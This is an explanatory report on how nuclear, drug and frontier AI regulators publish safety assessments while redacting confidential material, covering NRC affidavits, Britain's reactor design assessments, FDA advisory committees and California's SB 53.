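*The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that makers of most AI devices in Europe don't have to publish a summary, because the devices are neither implants nor class III. Eudamed records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI. A doctor treating an 80-year-old may have no public source that shows how well a program works for patients of that age.

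Regulators could fix much of this by adding a few headings to the summary. They could ask where the training data came from, whether the test patients came from other hospitals, and how accurate the software was for each age group. Developers could answer all three questions without publishing the software or any patient's records.

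## How do nuclear regulators publish a safety assessment while protecting secrets?

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States usually gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both the full text of its confidential technical reports and a public version with the secret passages cut out. A manager at the company has to justify the cuts in a sworn statement. In Britain, the reactor's designer makes its own cuts, and outsiders rely more on what the regulator writes about the design.

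Nuclear regulators in both countries also face a problem that drug regulators rarely do, because information about how a plant could fail is useful to a saboteur as well as to an engineer checking its safety. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC removed more than 1,000 documents from its website, and it took three years to tell a congressman what types of document they were.

### Filing the same report twice

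An application starts with a safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant, analyzes possible accidents and argues that the consequences of each would stay within legal limits. Parts of the argument depend on separate technical reports, such as one on a computer program that predicts how hot the fuel would get. The NRC publishes these documents, along with its questions and the company's answers, in an online library called ADAMS.

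If a report contains commercial secrets, the company prepares a second version with empty brackets in place of the secrets. The rule in the eCFR also requires the company to give the reason for secrecy, such as a trade secret, next to each passage. A manager specifically assigned to review the material must sign an affidavit, and if the secret belongs to a supplier, the supplier must sign.

The NRC then asks whether the owner has kept the information confidential, whether companies customarily do so and have a rational basis for it, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already available in public sources. If the claim is valid, the NRC weighs it against the public interest.

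If the NRC rejects a claim, it gives the company its reasons and a publication date. A company can ask for a document back, but only if the NRC hasn't relied on it in a decision and nobody has made a freedom of information request for it.

When the staff finish their review, they publish a safety evaluation that sets out what the company claimed, what the staff checked and any conditions on their approval. They put brackets around any secrets they quote. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews reactor applications.

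### What can a reader learn from an empty bracket?

Suppose a company has calculated how hot the metal tubes around its fuel would get if a large pipe broke. American rules generally limit that temperature to 2,200°F. The public version of the report might read, "The peak temperature was [ ]°F, which is below the limit of 2,200°F."

An engineer outside the company can tell which accident it analysed, what it calculated and which limit it applied, but not whether the design passed by 400 degrees or by four. The size of the margin would matter if someone later found that the computer program gave answers 50 degrees too low. The company could probably have written "more than 200°F below the limit" without giving away its method. The safety evaluation might also offer some reassurance if the NRC's staff ran their own calculation and described how it compared.

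Redactions can leave the reason for withholding text unclear. One Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document has the words "Text Withheld Under 10 CFR 2.390" in place of whole blocks of text. That section of the federal code covers plant security, trade secrets, medical files, law enforcement records and even maps of wells. A reader who sees only the section number can't tell what kind of harm the NRC was worried about, so she can't judge whether to contest the redaction. The NRC makes companies give the specific reason beside each passage they want withheld, and it could do the same for its own redactions.

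Some outsiders can see the redacted information. The NRC may let the parties to a licensing hearing, such as a group of neighbours who oppose a reactor, inspect commercial secrets under a protective order. The hearing can go into closed session to discuss them. If the NRC later decides that the information should be public, it also releases the transcript of that session.

Secrecy hinders the opponents less here than it would have hindered Peter Doshi in Canada. They mainly have to persuade the judges, who can read the same pages, though everyone else still has to trust the outcome.

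A company's confidentiality markings also expire after ten years unless it justifies a longer period, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for business information provided to the NRC*. Even then, someone has to request the text, and if the NRC thinks it may still be confidential, the company gets 30 days to object in detail. A reactor can run for decades, so an engineer studying an ageing plant may be able to get material that was secret when the plant was new.

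Nobody seems to have measured how often companies claim confidentiality for too much information. They have an obvious motive to overclaim, since the usual penalty is just that the NRC rejects the claim. The NRC has to notify the company of each decision, so it could fairly easily publish the share of claims it rejects, as the EMA has done.

### Commercial secrets and security secrets

The affidavit system applies only to commercial claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Sensitive Information* explains that the agency protects details of a plant's physical and cyber security without asking for an affidavit. The most strictly controlled information has its own laws and handling rules.

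| Type of information | Example | How the NRC handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A method for calculating fuel temperature | The company marks it and files an affidavit, and the NRC can still publish it in the public interest |
| Personal | Medical records of plant staff | The NRC withholds it without an affidavit |
| Security-related | Physical protection or cyber security that falls outside the two stricter categories below | The NRC withholds it without an affidavit |
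| Safeguards Information | Detailed plans for guarding a reactor | Only people who have passed checks and need it for their work may see it |
| Classified | Nuclear weapons design | Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it |

A simpler procedure makes sense for security information. A company gains no commercial advantage by hiding where its guards are, and a written explanation of why a particular door is vulnerable would itself be a secret. But this also means that nobody has to explain publicly how disclosing each passage would cause harm, so the public can't challenge the reasoning. The agency's judgment about what might help an attacker therefore matters much more than its judgment about commercial claims.

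The rules for the stricter categories may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed revising how companies handle Safeguards Information, as part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory burden.

### What did the NRC remove after September 2001?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) first step was fairly narrow. On 4 October 2001, it told staff that it was deleting two types of document from its public sites, the emergency plans for specific plants and a series called Plant Information Books. The agency didn't want to make them convenient to find, though its *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001) admitted that people could still get both on paper or microfiche from many places around the country.

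About a week later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down its whole website. According to an internal note, the Defense Department had ordered the shutdown, staff were confused about what they could still give the public, and offices were handling requests "possibly inconsistently". Some carried on as usual but turned down requests for anything they considered sensitive. The site came back on 17 October, according to the agency's slides, and its contents returned in stages. Calls and emails to the agency's public document room had doubled, and even companies that owned nuclear plants were calling for help.

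Public Citizen's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Indiscriminately Denies Citizens Information* complained that other agencies had been far more selective. The Department of Transportation, for instance, had removed only the pages showing a national pipeline map. An NRC spokesman told the group that the shutdown was not a response to any specific threat. This is a strong criticism of the decision to take everything down, but a weaker one of removing particular documents, because an agency can't wait for a specific threat before deciding that a floor plan is sensitive.

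The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also refused to describe what it had removed. Its *Response to Inquiries* (2001) said the agency could not list even the types of information removed, because a list might help someone looking for that information. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, asked for a list in November 2001. In March 2002, the agency promised to send him the categories once its review was over, but it did not send them.

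Markey asked again and got his answer in December 2004. In its letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) apologised for what it called an inadvertent failure and named 11 categories of information. Some were obviously sensitive, such as the coordinates of facilities and inspections of how well plants could respond to an attack. Others were central to any independent check of safety, including a model the NRC uses to estimate accident risk, data on spent fuel pools, and documents from a programme that examined how each plant would cope with external events such as earthquakes.

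The letter undermines the agency's earlier reason for keeping quiet. If the NRC could safely name the categories in 2004, it could probably have named them in 2001. Such a redaction statement wouldn't have let anyone check the risk model, but critics would have known the model was missing and could have argued about it.

The NRC had already had to repeat its review. The first had concentrated on power reactors and some fuel facilities, but in October 2004 the agency learned that sensitive documents about research reactors and users of radioactive materials might still be online. It suspended public access to ADAMS on 25 October because it had no quick way to block only the suspect files. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) said it had never allowed classified or safeguards material on its website. The suspect documents had therefore fallen outside these two strictest categories, and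 staff had to write new criteria for screening them.

In Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004), one critic said that the suspension had nothing to do with national security and was a response to officials' embarrassment. He expected very little to be available for months. In Nextgov's earlier *NRC library goes off-line* (2004), the agency's spokesman said it had struggled since 2001 to reconcile its duty to be open with the need to keep useful information from terrorists. He also said the agency had been talking with the nuclear industry about new criteria for withholding information.

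Licensing cases continued while the library was closed. The NRC told Markey that many of the necessary documents were still available, that people could ask for urgent ones individually, and that it might extend some deadlines. It also said that companies had no special access to ADAMS, but companies already had copies of their own files, so the closure still put their opponents at a disadvantage.

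Markey also complained that the NRC had told its licensing boards to reject objections based on terrorism because the threat was too speculative, yet was now closing its library because of terrorism. The NRC replied that it had ruled only that environmental law did not require it to consider worst-case security scenarios, and that it had never compared the two threats. The positions may be legally compatible, but together they put opponents of a licence at a disadvantage, since opponents couldn't cite the risk of an attack and had access to fewer documents because of it.

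### The disappearing statement of harm

When a company claimed a commercial secret, the NRC used to consider a fifth question, whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position, given the information's value, what it had cost to develop and how easily others could duplicate it. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) deleted that question in November 2025, with immediate effect.

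The agency made the change because the Supreme Court had rejected the substantial-harm test in *Argus Leader*. It didn't ask for public comments because it regarded the change as purely procedural. It expected companies to save a little work and found no disadvantages.

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) said the change was smaller than it looked. Companies still had to include a specific statement of harm in their affidavits, and the NRC still had to weigh their concerns against the public's right to know. The law firm suggested that companies might want to keep explaining the competitive harm, especially where it wasn't obvious. It also noted that the change appeared to affect the public interest to some degree, though the public had no chance to comment on it.

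The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Modernization* (2026), a rule published on 11 August, would remove the statement of harm from the affidavit. The company would still have to identify each passage, give the legal basis for withholding it and address the four remaining questions. The rule would also replace references to protecting a company's "competitive position" with the vaguer phrase "identified information". The Commission describes these changes as administrative and says they preserve its balance between secrecy and openness.

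That is hard to accept, because the NRC would still have to weigh the public's right to know against the company's "demonstrated concern" for protecting its information, but the company would no longer have to say what harm it feared. For the bracketed fuel temperature, it could show that it had always kept the number secret and that its competitors do the same. The NRC's staff would then have to guess what would happen if a rival saw the number.

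The *Argus Leader* ruling doesn't seem to require this, because it didn't stop agencies from asking companies about harm before exercising their discretion. The NRC would still have to foresee harm before refusing a freedom of information request, so if someone requested the fuel temperature, it would probably have to ask the company anyway. By then the public version might have been online for years, and readers who didn't make a request would never benefit from the answer.

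The August rule was due to take effect on 26 October unless the NRC received a significant adverse comment by 10 September. If it did, it would have to withdraw the rule and respond to the comments first. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance submitted a comment, summarised in its *Summary of the Nuclear Bills* (2026), that raised concerns about other parts of the rule, which would let the agency skip some public comment periods and change how its advisory committees work.

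It's too early to know whether companies will bracket more text as a result. Someone could find out by comparing the public versions of similar reports filed before and after the changes.

### In Britain, the designer makes the cuts

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) will assess a reactor design before anyone has applied to build it at a particular site. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, and the designer pays for it. According to ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the designer and the regulators both publish detailed information, and the designer also runs a public comment process.

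The assessment has three steps. The designer and ONR first agree on the scope, then ONR looks for any fundamental problem that could rule the design out, and finally it examines samples of the safety and security cases in detail. ONR reports after each step. A design that gets through all three can receive a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which lasts ten years but isn't permission to build.

ONR keeps a formal record of unresolved matters. If it is largely satisfied after the third step but has a significant concern that the designer could resolve, it lists the concern as a GDA Issue. The designer must resolve it before ONR will consider letting anyone start building the parts that matter for safety. ONR also lists Assessment Findings, which it leaves to the company that eventually builds the plant, for instance because the answer depends on the site. Each one has its own identifier, so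 an outsider can look for it years later and check what happened.

Outsiders have less to go on when they want to contest a redaction. The designer of the UK HPR1000, a British version of a Chinese reactor, published drafts of its safety documents during the third step of what was then a four-step assessment. General Nuclear System Limited's *Step 3* says that some documents might contain commercially sensitive, export-controlled or sensitive nuclear information, and that the company decided for itself what to remove, in line with the official guidance.

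Export control is another reason for secrecy, though it rarely applies to drugs. A government may restrict the export of reactor technology even if the designer is willing to publish it.

Britain doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the American affidavit, which requires the designer to justify each redaction. If ONR's own reports are good, this matters less than it would in the United States. Its inspectors read the full documents, so they can describe a weakness in their own words even when the designer has blacked out the page where they found it. But they could miss a weakness or leave it out because they thought it unimportant, and the designer's redactions could then stop anyone else from finding it.

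### What did ONR publish about the Holtec reactor?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2026) shows how much a regulator can reveal without publishing secrets. Holtec, an American company, wants to build small reactors in pairs, with each reactor producing about 320 megawatts of electricity. During the assessment's 18-month second step, Holtec gave ONR more than 400 documents and held over 160 meetings and other exchanges with its staff. ONR assessed the design under 21 topics, wrote a report on each and summarised the reports in a public overview.

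ONR reached a favourable conclusion, but with large reservations. It found no fundamental shortfall that would prevent construction, but it raised 14 regulatory observations, which are formal concerns that the designer must produce a plan to resolve. ONR warned that any of them could become a fundamental shortfall if Holtec did not resolve it. In several areas, the analysis of possible faults was too immature for ONR to decide whether the design was adequate.

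Some of the findings are quite specific. ONR was confident that the reactor could meet its numerical safety targets except at Llyn Trawsfynydd, a lake in Wales and one of the possible sites. Holtec's analysis suggested that radiation doses there could be too high, although a larger lake with more river flow might lower them.

ONR was also concerned about how Holtec tracks the requirements its design must meet. The company relied on experienced staff to identify and record them, and ONR thought a maturing reactor design needed a more systematic process. ONR recorded this as observation 12 and accepted Holtec's plan to introduce specialised software. It also stated plainly that Holtec had never built or operated a reactor, though it approved of the company's efforts to recruit people who had.

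None of this required ONR to publish Holtec's drawings or calculations. A reader can't check from the overview alone whether ONR was right about the lake. But she knows which result to look for in Holtec's documents, and that ONR reached its favourable conclusion despite several gaps in the evidence.

### Do public comments change anything?

By the time ONR wrote its overview, the public had sent Holtec eight comments, fewer than one for every two topics. ONR read all of them and concluded that none had directly affected its assessment.

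The UK HPR1000's designer says in its account of the third step that ONR considered the comments submitted before 25 October 2019, almost a year after the step began. The designer doesn't state how many comments it received or whether any led to a change.

Eight comments are too few to show that outsiders can't find faults in a reactor design. Few people have the expertise to read a safety case, and those who do may not want to spend weeks on it without pay. Holtec also had no specific British site under assessment, and someone who lives near a proposed reactor has a much stronger reason to read the documents than someone who lives near one of many possible sites. The Tamiflu reviewers, by contrast, wanted to check a particular claim.

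The process may also discourage serious critics. They have to send their comments to the company whose design they are criticising, and they have no equivalent of an American hearing where they can demand an answer. ONR could make commenting more worthwhile by publishing a short reply to each technical point, stating whether its inspectors had already considered it.

Designers can also limit how much assessment there is to read by stopping the process early. Holtec's assessment was the first to begin with the intention of stopping after the second step, and the company has no plans for a third. Holtec therefore won't get a Design Acceptance Confirmation, and ONR will carry out its detailed assessment only if someone proposes to build the reactor at a particular site. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 finished the second step in 2025. When ONR published its report on Holtec, only the Rolls-Royce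 SMR was in the third step.

This is reasonable for a design that is still changing, since ONR would waste time examining parts the company was about to replace. But a press release announcing that a reactor had completed its British assessment could easily mislead readers about how much ONR had checked.

Holtec's reactor may soon provide a better test of both systems. The company is developing the same design for a site at Palisades in Michigan and planned to apply to the NRC for a construction permit in 2026. Outsiders could then compare the NRC's questions with ONR's 14 observations to see whether either regulator had missed something, and check whether a passage that Holtec removed in one country was readable in the other.

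## What does publishing documents before the decision add?

EPARs and FDA approval packages are published after the decisions they explain, so outsiders who find a mistake in one have to persuade the regulator to change its mind when patients are already taking the drug. Reactor designers in Britain invite comments before the regulators decide, but Holtec received only eight.

Two American regulators make more of the argument public before they decide. The FDA's advisory committees debate drugs in open meetings, after the agency has posted its staff's doubts online. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards publishes its opinion of a reactor before the NRC decides whether to license it. These committees can only advise. Since 2025, FDA officials have contradicted one another about whether they want meetings on individual drugs, and the White House has ordered the NRC to cut its committee's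 work to the legal minimum.

### How an FDA committee meeting works

The FDA has separate committees for fields such as cancer, heart disease and vaccines. A drug committee usually has about a dozen voting members, most of them doctors or researchers from universities and hospitals, along with a statistician and a consumer representative. A representative of the drug industry has traditionally sat with them without a vote.

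In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said employees of regulated companies would no longer serve on the agency's advisory committees unless the law required it. He called their membership a "cozy relationship" in the announcement. These members had no vote, so the change can't have affected many decisions. An August 2026 Federal Register notice still provides for an industry member when a committee acts as a medical device panel.

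Under a 2007 law, the FDA must either take a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. The agency can therefore skip almost any of these meetings by writing a few sentences of explanation.

Before a committee meeting, the company and the FDA's staff usually each write a briefing document about the evidence, and the FDA aims to post both at least two business days ahead. The law allows the same redactions as for a freedom of information request, but the FDA encourages companies to write a version it can release in full, and many of these documents are marked on the cover as needing no redaction. Companies have good reason to cooperate because they want the committee to see their best results. They leave out manufacturing details and individual patients' data, and the committee can close part of a meeting to discuss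 secrets.

For the invented heart pill, the staff's document might show that the benefit disappears under a harsher assumption about the 600 dropouts. A statistician could point out an error in that calculation before the FDA decides. But the deadline for asking to speak usually falls weeks before the meeting, so she would have to sign up before she knew what the staff had found.

FDA rules require at least an hour for the public to speak. The agency asks speakers whether a company paid for their trip, but they don't have to answer. After the discussion, committee members vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead, and then explain their votes one by one. The explanations are often more useful than the vote count, because a member who votes yes may name a condition that the FDA could adopt.

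### How often does the FDA follow the vote?

In *JAMA Health Forum* (2023), Daval and colleagues counted 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They compared 298 votes with the FDA's actions by November 2022 and found that 262, or 88%, matched. The FDA approved the drug or new use after 97% of favourable votes and withheld approval after 67% of unfavourable ones.

A company that wins the vote can therefore be fairly confident of approval, while one that loses still has about a one in three chance of getting it eventually. The study counted approvals granted after some companies came back with new data or asked for a narrower use, so this doesn't mean the FDA ignored a third of the warnings.

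An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross in the *Milbank Quarterly* (2019) covered a wider range of questions from 2008 to 2015. The FDA did not follow its committees' advice 22% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

Neither study shows how much the committees influenced the FDA. Members form their views largely from the staff's briefing document, so when a committee and the FDA agree, either could have persuaded the other. Looking only at drugs on which the staff had published a clear view and the committee disagreed would be more informative.

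### Aducanumab: a split that everyone could read

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on neurological drugs about aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large, identically designed trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. Biogen later analysed more data and found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in one trial and 2% more in the other.

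Two days before the meeting, the FDA posted a briefing document that it had, unusually, written jointly with Biogen. The clinical reviewers found the successful trial highly persuasive. An FDA statistician's review, attached to the same document, concluded that the evidence as a whole didn't support the drug. Outsiders could therefore read both sides of the FDA's internal dispute seven months before its decision.

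The committee sided with the statistician.

| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, viewed without regard to the other one, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early trial provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all of this, is it reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

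The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, for a reason the committee hadn't debated. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told members that the agency wasn't using amyloid in this way. Three committee members resigned.

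Advance publication probably limited the consequences of the approval, though it didn't prevent the approval itself. Doctors and insurers had known for months about the statistician's objections and the vote. Several large hospitals declined to give aducanumab, and in April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had launched the drug at $56,000 a year per patient but earned only about $3 million from it in 2021. It gave up the drug in January 2024.

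The staff reviews that the FDA publishes after approval would have revealed the same split. But they wouldn't have shown eleven outside experts explaining in public why they were unconvinced, and critics would have had to wait until Biogen was selling the drug to start their work.

### Why the reactor committee's letters are public

The reactor committee has a public role because the government overrode one of its warnings. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee wrote in an internal report that the application didn't contain enough information to show that the reactor could run safely, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a conditional construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress established the committee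 by statute, made it review every application for a commercial power reactor, and required its reports to be public unless classified.

The committee has up to 15 experts, who report directly to the NRC's commissioners. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* puts the work at about 100 days a year, and members need a security clearance and may have to sell shares that pose a conflict. The committee publishes its agendas beforehand, and the public can watch open sessions of the full committee online, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Committee Refines Virtual Meeting Protocols* (2025). PolicyRisk's *NRC ACRS Announces 2025 Meeting Procedures and Flexibility* (2025) adds that people who want members to consider written comments should send them five days before the meeting.

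Members close a session when they need to discuss commercial or security secrets. They can read the bracketed text missing from the public version of a filing, so outsiders may learn from a published letter how serious a problem is even if the numbers stay secret.

The committee writes its letter after the NRC's staff have drafted their safety evaluation. It looks at the reactor as a whole, while the staff mostly check whether each part complies with the rules. If the committee recommends changes, the staff explain in a published response what they will change or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any remaining dispute.

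Bowen and colleagues give several examples of the committee's influence. In 1959 it refused to call a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, acceptably safe without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 its concern that a control rod could be ejected from the core of the Connecticut Yankee plant led to changes in the design of large reactors. In 1966 it complained that nobody was paying enough attention to emergency planning, and the government eventually set minimum requirements for it.

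### The boron problem in NuScale's reactor

NuScale Power, an American company, applied to the NRC to certify a small reactor that could cool itself after an accident without pumps, outside power or operators. The water in the reactor contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps control the chain reaction. During emergency cooling, water would boil in the core, leaving boron behind, and the steam would condense elsewhere and flow back. The committee realised that the returning water could contain very little boron and that, if enough of it reached the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

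The committee raised this in March 2020, three years after the NRC's staff began their review. NuScale altered the design, partly by adding small holes to an internal wall so that water richer in boron could mix with the returning water. In its July 2020 letter, the committee concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk, but it was still concerned that operators trying to recover from an accident might push diluted water into the core by mistake. It wanted this examined further before anyone ran the plant.

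The staff completed their safety evaluation the following month, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. In May 2025, the NRC approved NuScale's more powerful version, which automatically adds boron to the water during emergency cooling.

An independent expert group with full access found this flaw, and the public documents alone might never have been enough to reveal it. Publication mattered more after the flaw was found. By August 2020, *Science* was reporting critics' doubts about whether the reactor was "walk-away safe", and those critics could cite the committee's letters without seeing NuScale's confidential calculations. The staff and the company also had to address a specific problem that anyone could ask about later.

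### What do these meetings cost?

Committee reviews take time, though less than their opponents suggest. Bowen and colleagues calculated that the reactor committee's reviews took up about 3% to 11% of the total time for new licences, before recent efforts to speed them up. In a 42-month licensing review, roughly as long as NuScale's, that is one to five months. They couldn't estimate the cost reliably because the NRC doesn't disclose how many hours its staff spend on the committee. Richard Meserve, one of Bowen's two co-authors, used to chair the NRC, so he knows the process well but may also be inclined to defend it.

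Companies often rehearse for months with mock committees before FDA advisory committee meetings, but skipping the meetings may not save time. When the meetings stopped in early 2025, Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Freeze Raises Concerns Of Delayed, More Controversial Approvals* reported fears that their absence would delay approvals or leave the agency less well informed.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem, because the people who know most about a drug have often worked for its maker. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or consultant disclosed a conflict. Excluding those people would generally have made the voting margins less favourable to the drug, but it wouldn't have reversed any majority.

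In a larger 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members whose only financial tie was to the company under review voted for its product about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that the FDA should worry most about exclusive ties, and that a blanket ban on industry ties would exclude useful people for little benefit.

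Early publication also moves share prices. Biogen's shares rose by about 44% on the day the FDA posted the aducanumab document, then fell by about 28% on the first trading day after the committee voted. Some investors lost a lot of money because they trusted the enthusiastic part of the document. But the information had to come out eventually, and posting it for everyone at a fixed time is fairer than a leak.

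The agency can also influence a committee's answer through the questions it asks. Several members objected to being asked to judge aducanumab's successful trial "without regard" to the failed one, and the statistician Scott Emerson compared this to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the holes. Because the FDA publishes its questions and the transcript, outsiders could see the framing and the objections. The FDA could go further by letting a committee add one question, which might have brought up accelerated approval before the agency used it.

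### Has the FDA given up on meetings about individual drugs?

The FDA was holding fewer advisory committee meetings long before the current administration. Daval and colleagues found that drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times a year in 2020 and 2021. Early in 2025 the FDA's meeting calendar was empty for a time because the health department had restricted what its agencies could announce.

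Meetings resumed that spring. In May the cancer committee voted five to four against UroGen's drug for bladder cancer, but the FDA approved it about three weeks later. In July another committee voted ten to one against Otsuka's treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA turned it down.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop convening committees on individual drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* reported that he called the meetings "redundant" and a burden on both companies and the agency. He would still have consulted committees on general questions, such as how to regulate a class of drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he thought that meetings on specific drugs were mainly useful for showing the public how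 the FDA worked, and that publishing complete response letters provided similar transparency.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, found this reasoning "hard to follow". Its main flaw, as the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills explained, is that the letters contain the FDA's own views, whereas a committee gives the agency outside advice while it can still use it. The letters also come after the decision, and a letter could not have warned anyone about aducanumab, because the FDA approved it. The FDA also hasn't published the letters reliably since.

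Tidmarsh soon denied that the agency planned to abandon the meetings, according to AllMind's *Top drug regulator pushes back on report*, and he left the FDA in November. *Advisory committee meetings becoming a rarity at the FDA?* (Serebrov, 2025) suggested that the numbers supported Tidmarsh's original remarks. But the FDA hasn't ended meetings on individual products. In July 2026 a committee met to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

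In a public vote at another meeting that month, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as health treatments. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the result as a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and noted that there was little substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or beneficial. Another July edition of RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the panel met. Publishing the papers in advance lets outsiders see that the evidence is thin, but it does not give them a say in who votes.

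By September 2026 the agency's tone had changed. FDA (2026) called advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a nationwide search for new members. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, praised their independent scrutiny. The FDA has since changed leaders again. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The 2007 law largely lets the agency decide which meetings to hold, so each new leader can change the policy without asking Congress.

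### How far has the reactor committee been cut back?

The reactor committee has more legal protection, but the government has removed most of what the law doesn't require. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Executive Order 14300, Federal Register, 2025). NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* interprets the minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The commissioners can still refer other matters to the committee.

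The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards continues to publish criticism that outsiders can use. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), it supported a proposal to rewrite many of the NRC's licensing rules overall, but warned that such broad and rapid changes could contradict one another. It also said that draft guidance for choosing reactor sites was unclear about sudden surges in the chain reaction, which in some very small reactors could do far more harm than a loss of cooling.

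The letter came out eight days after the proposed rule, early enough for the public to use it in their comments. But the committee had spent six months discussing the subject with NRC staff in closed meetings, so readers can't tell which problems the staff had already fixed or declined to fix. The committee also told the NRC that it didn't need a reply, so outsiders will have to compare the final rule with the letter to find out whether the staff took the committee's advice.

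In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to make the narrower role permanent. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most" and help the agency make timely decisions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the change.

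*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, reports that the committee would no longer have to review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. The committee couldn't begin general safety studies without the commissioners' approval, and emergency planning outside the plant would be beyond its scope. The NRC estimates that each renewal would take 87.5 fewer hours of review, about two weeks' work for one person, and save $23,000 in travel. It also expects to save about $16 million by ending the committee's regular reviews of safety research.

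Dropping routine renewals from the committee's reviews is easy to defend, and Bowen and colleagues had suggested that the NRC reconsider that requirement. They also thought the committee might reasonably skip designs the NRC had already approved. But they wanted the committee itself to decide which reviews were unnecessary, partly because the Trump administration had challenged the NRC's independence. Under the new rule, the commissioners decide what the committee reviews beyond its legal duties. The committee would still have reviewed NuScale's boron problem, since the design was new, but it probably could not have issued its 1966 warning about emergency planning.

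Some members of Congress have similar worries about the wider programme, which covers 27 rulemakings. In a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they questioned whether the NRC had assessed the rules' combined effect on safety and independent oversight, and asked what part the reactor committee had played in developing them. The public can comment on the rule changing the reactor committee's role until 17 December, and it will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless a significant objection forces the NRC to withdraw it.

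## What must frontier AI developers publish now, and what may they redact?

Developers don't need approval from American or European regulators to release a frontier AI model, so those regulators don't publish anything like an EPAR or an NRC safety evaluation. The largest developers have to publish documents about their own safety work instead. Under the laws of California and New York, they decide what to redact. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice give officials the full text and publish a summary.

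Much of what outsiders know about these cuts comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. It has read confidential reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its opinion of what the company removed. In one report from early 2026, METR found that the five redactions hardly mattered. In November it said Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A British parliamentary committee has asked for the missing text, and Anthropic has refused.

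### California: explain the cut and keep the original

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they would do about the risk. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

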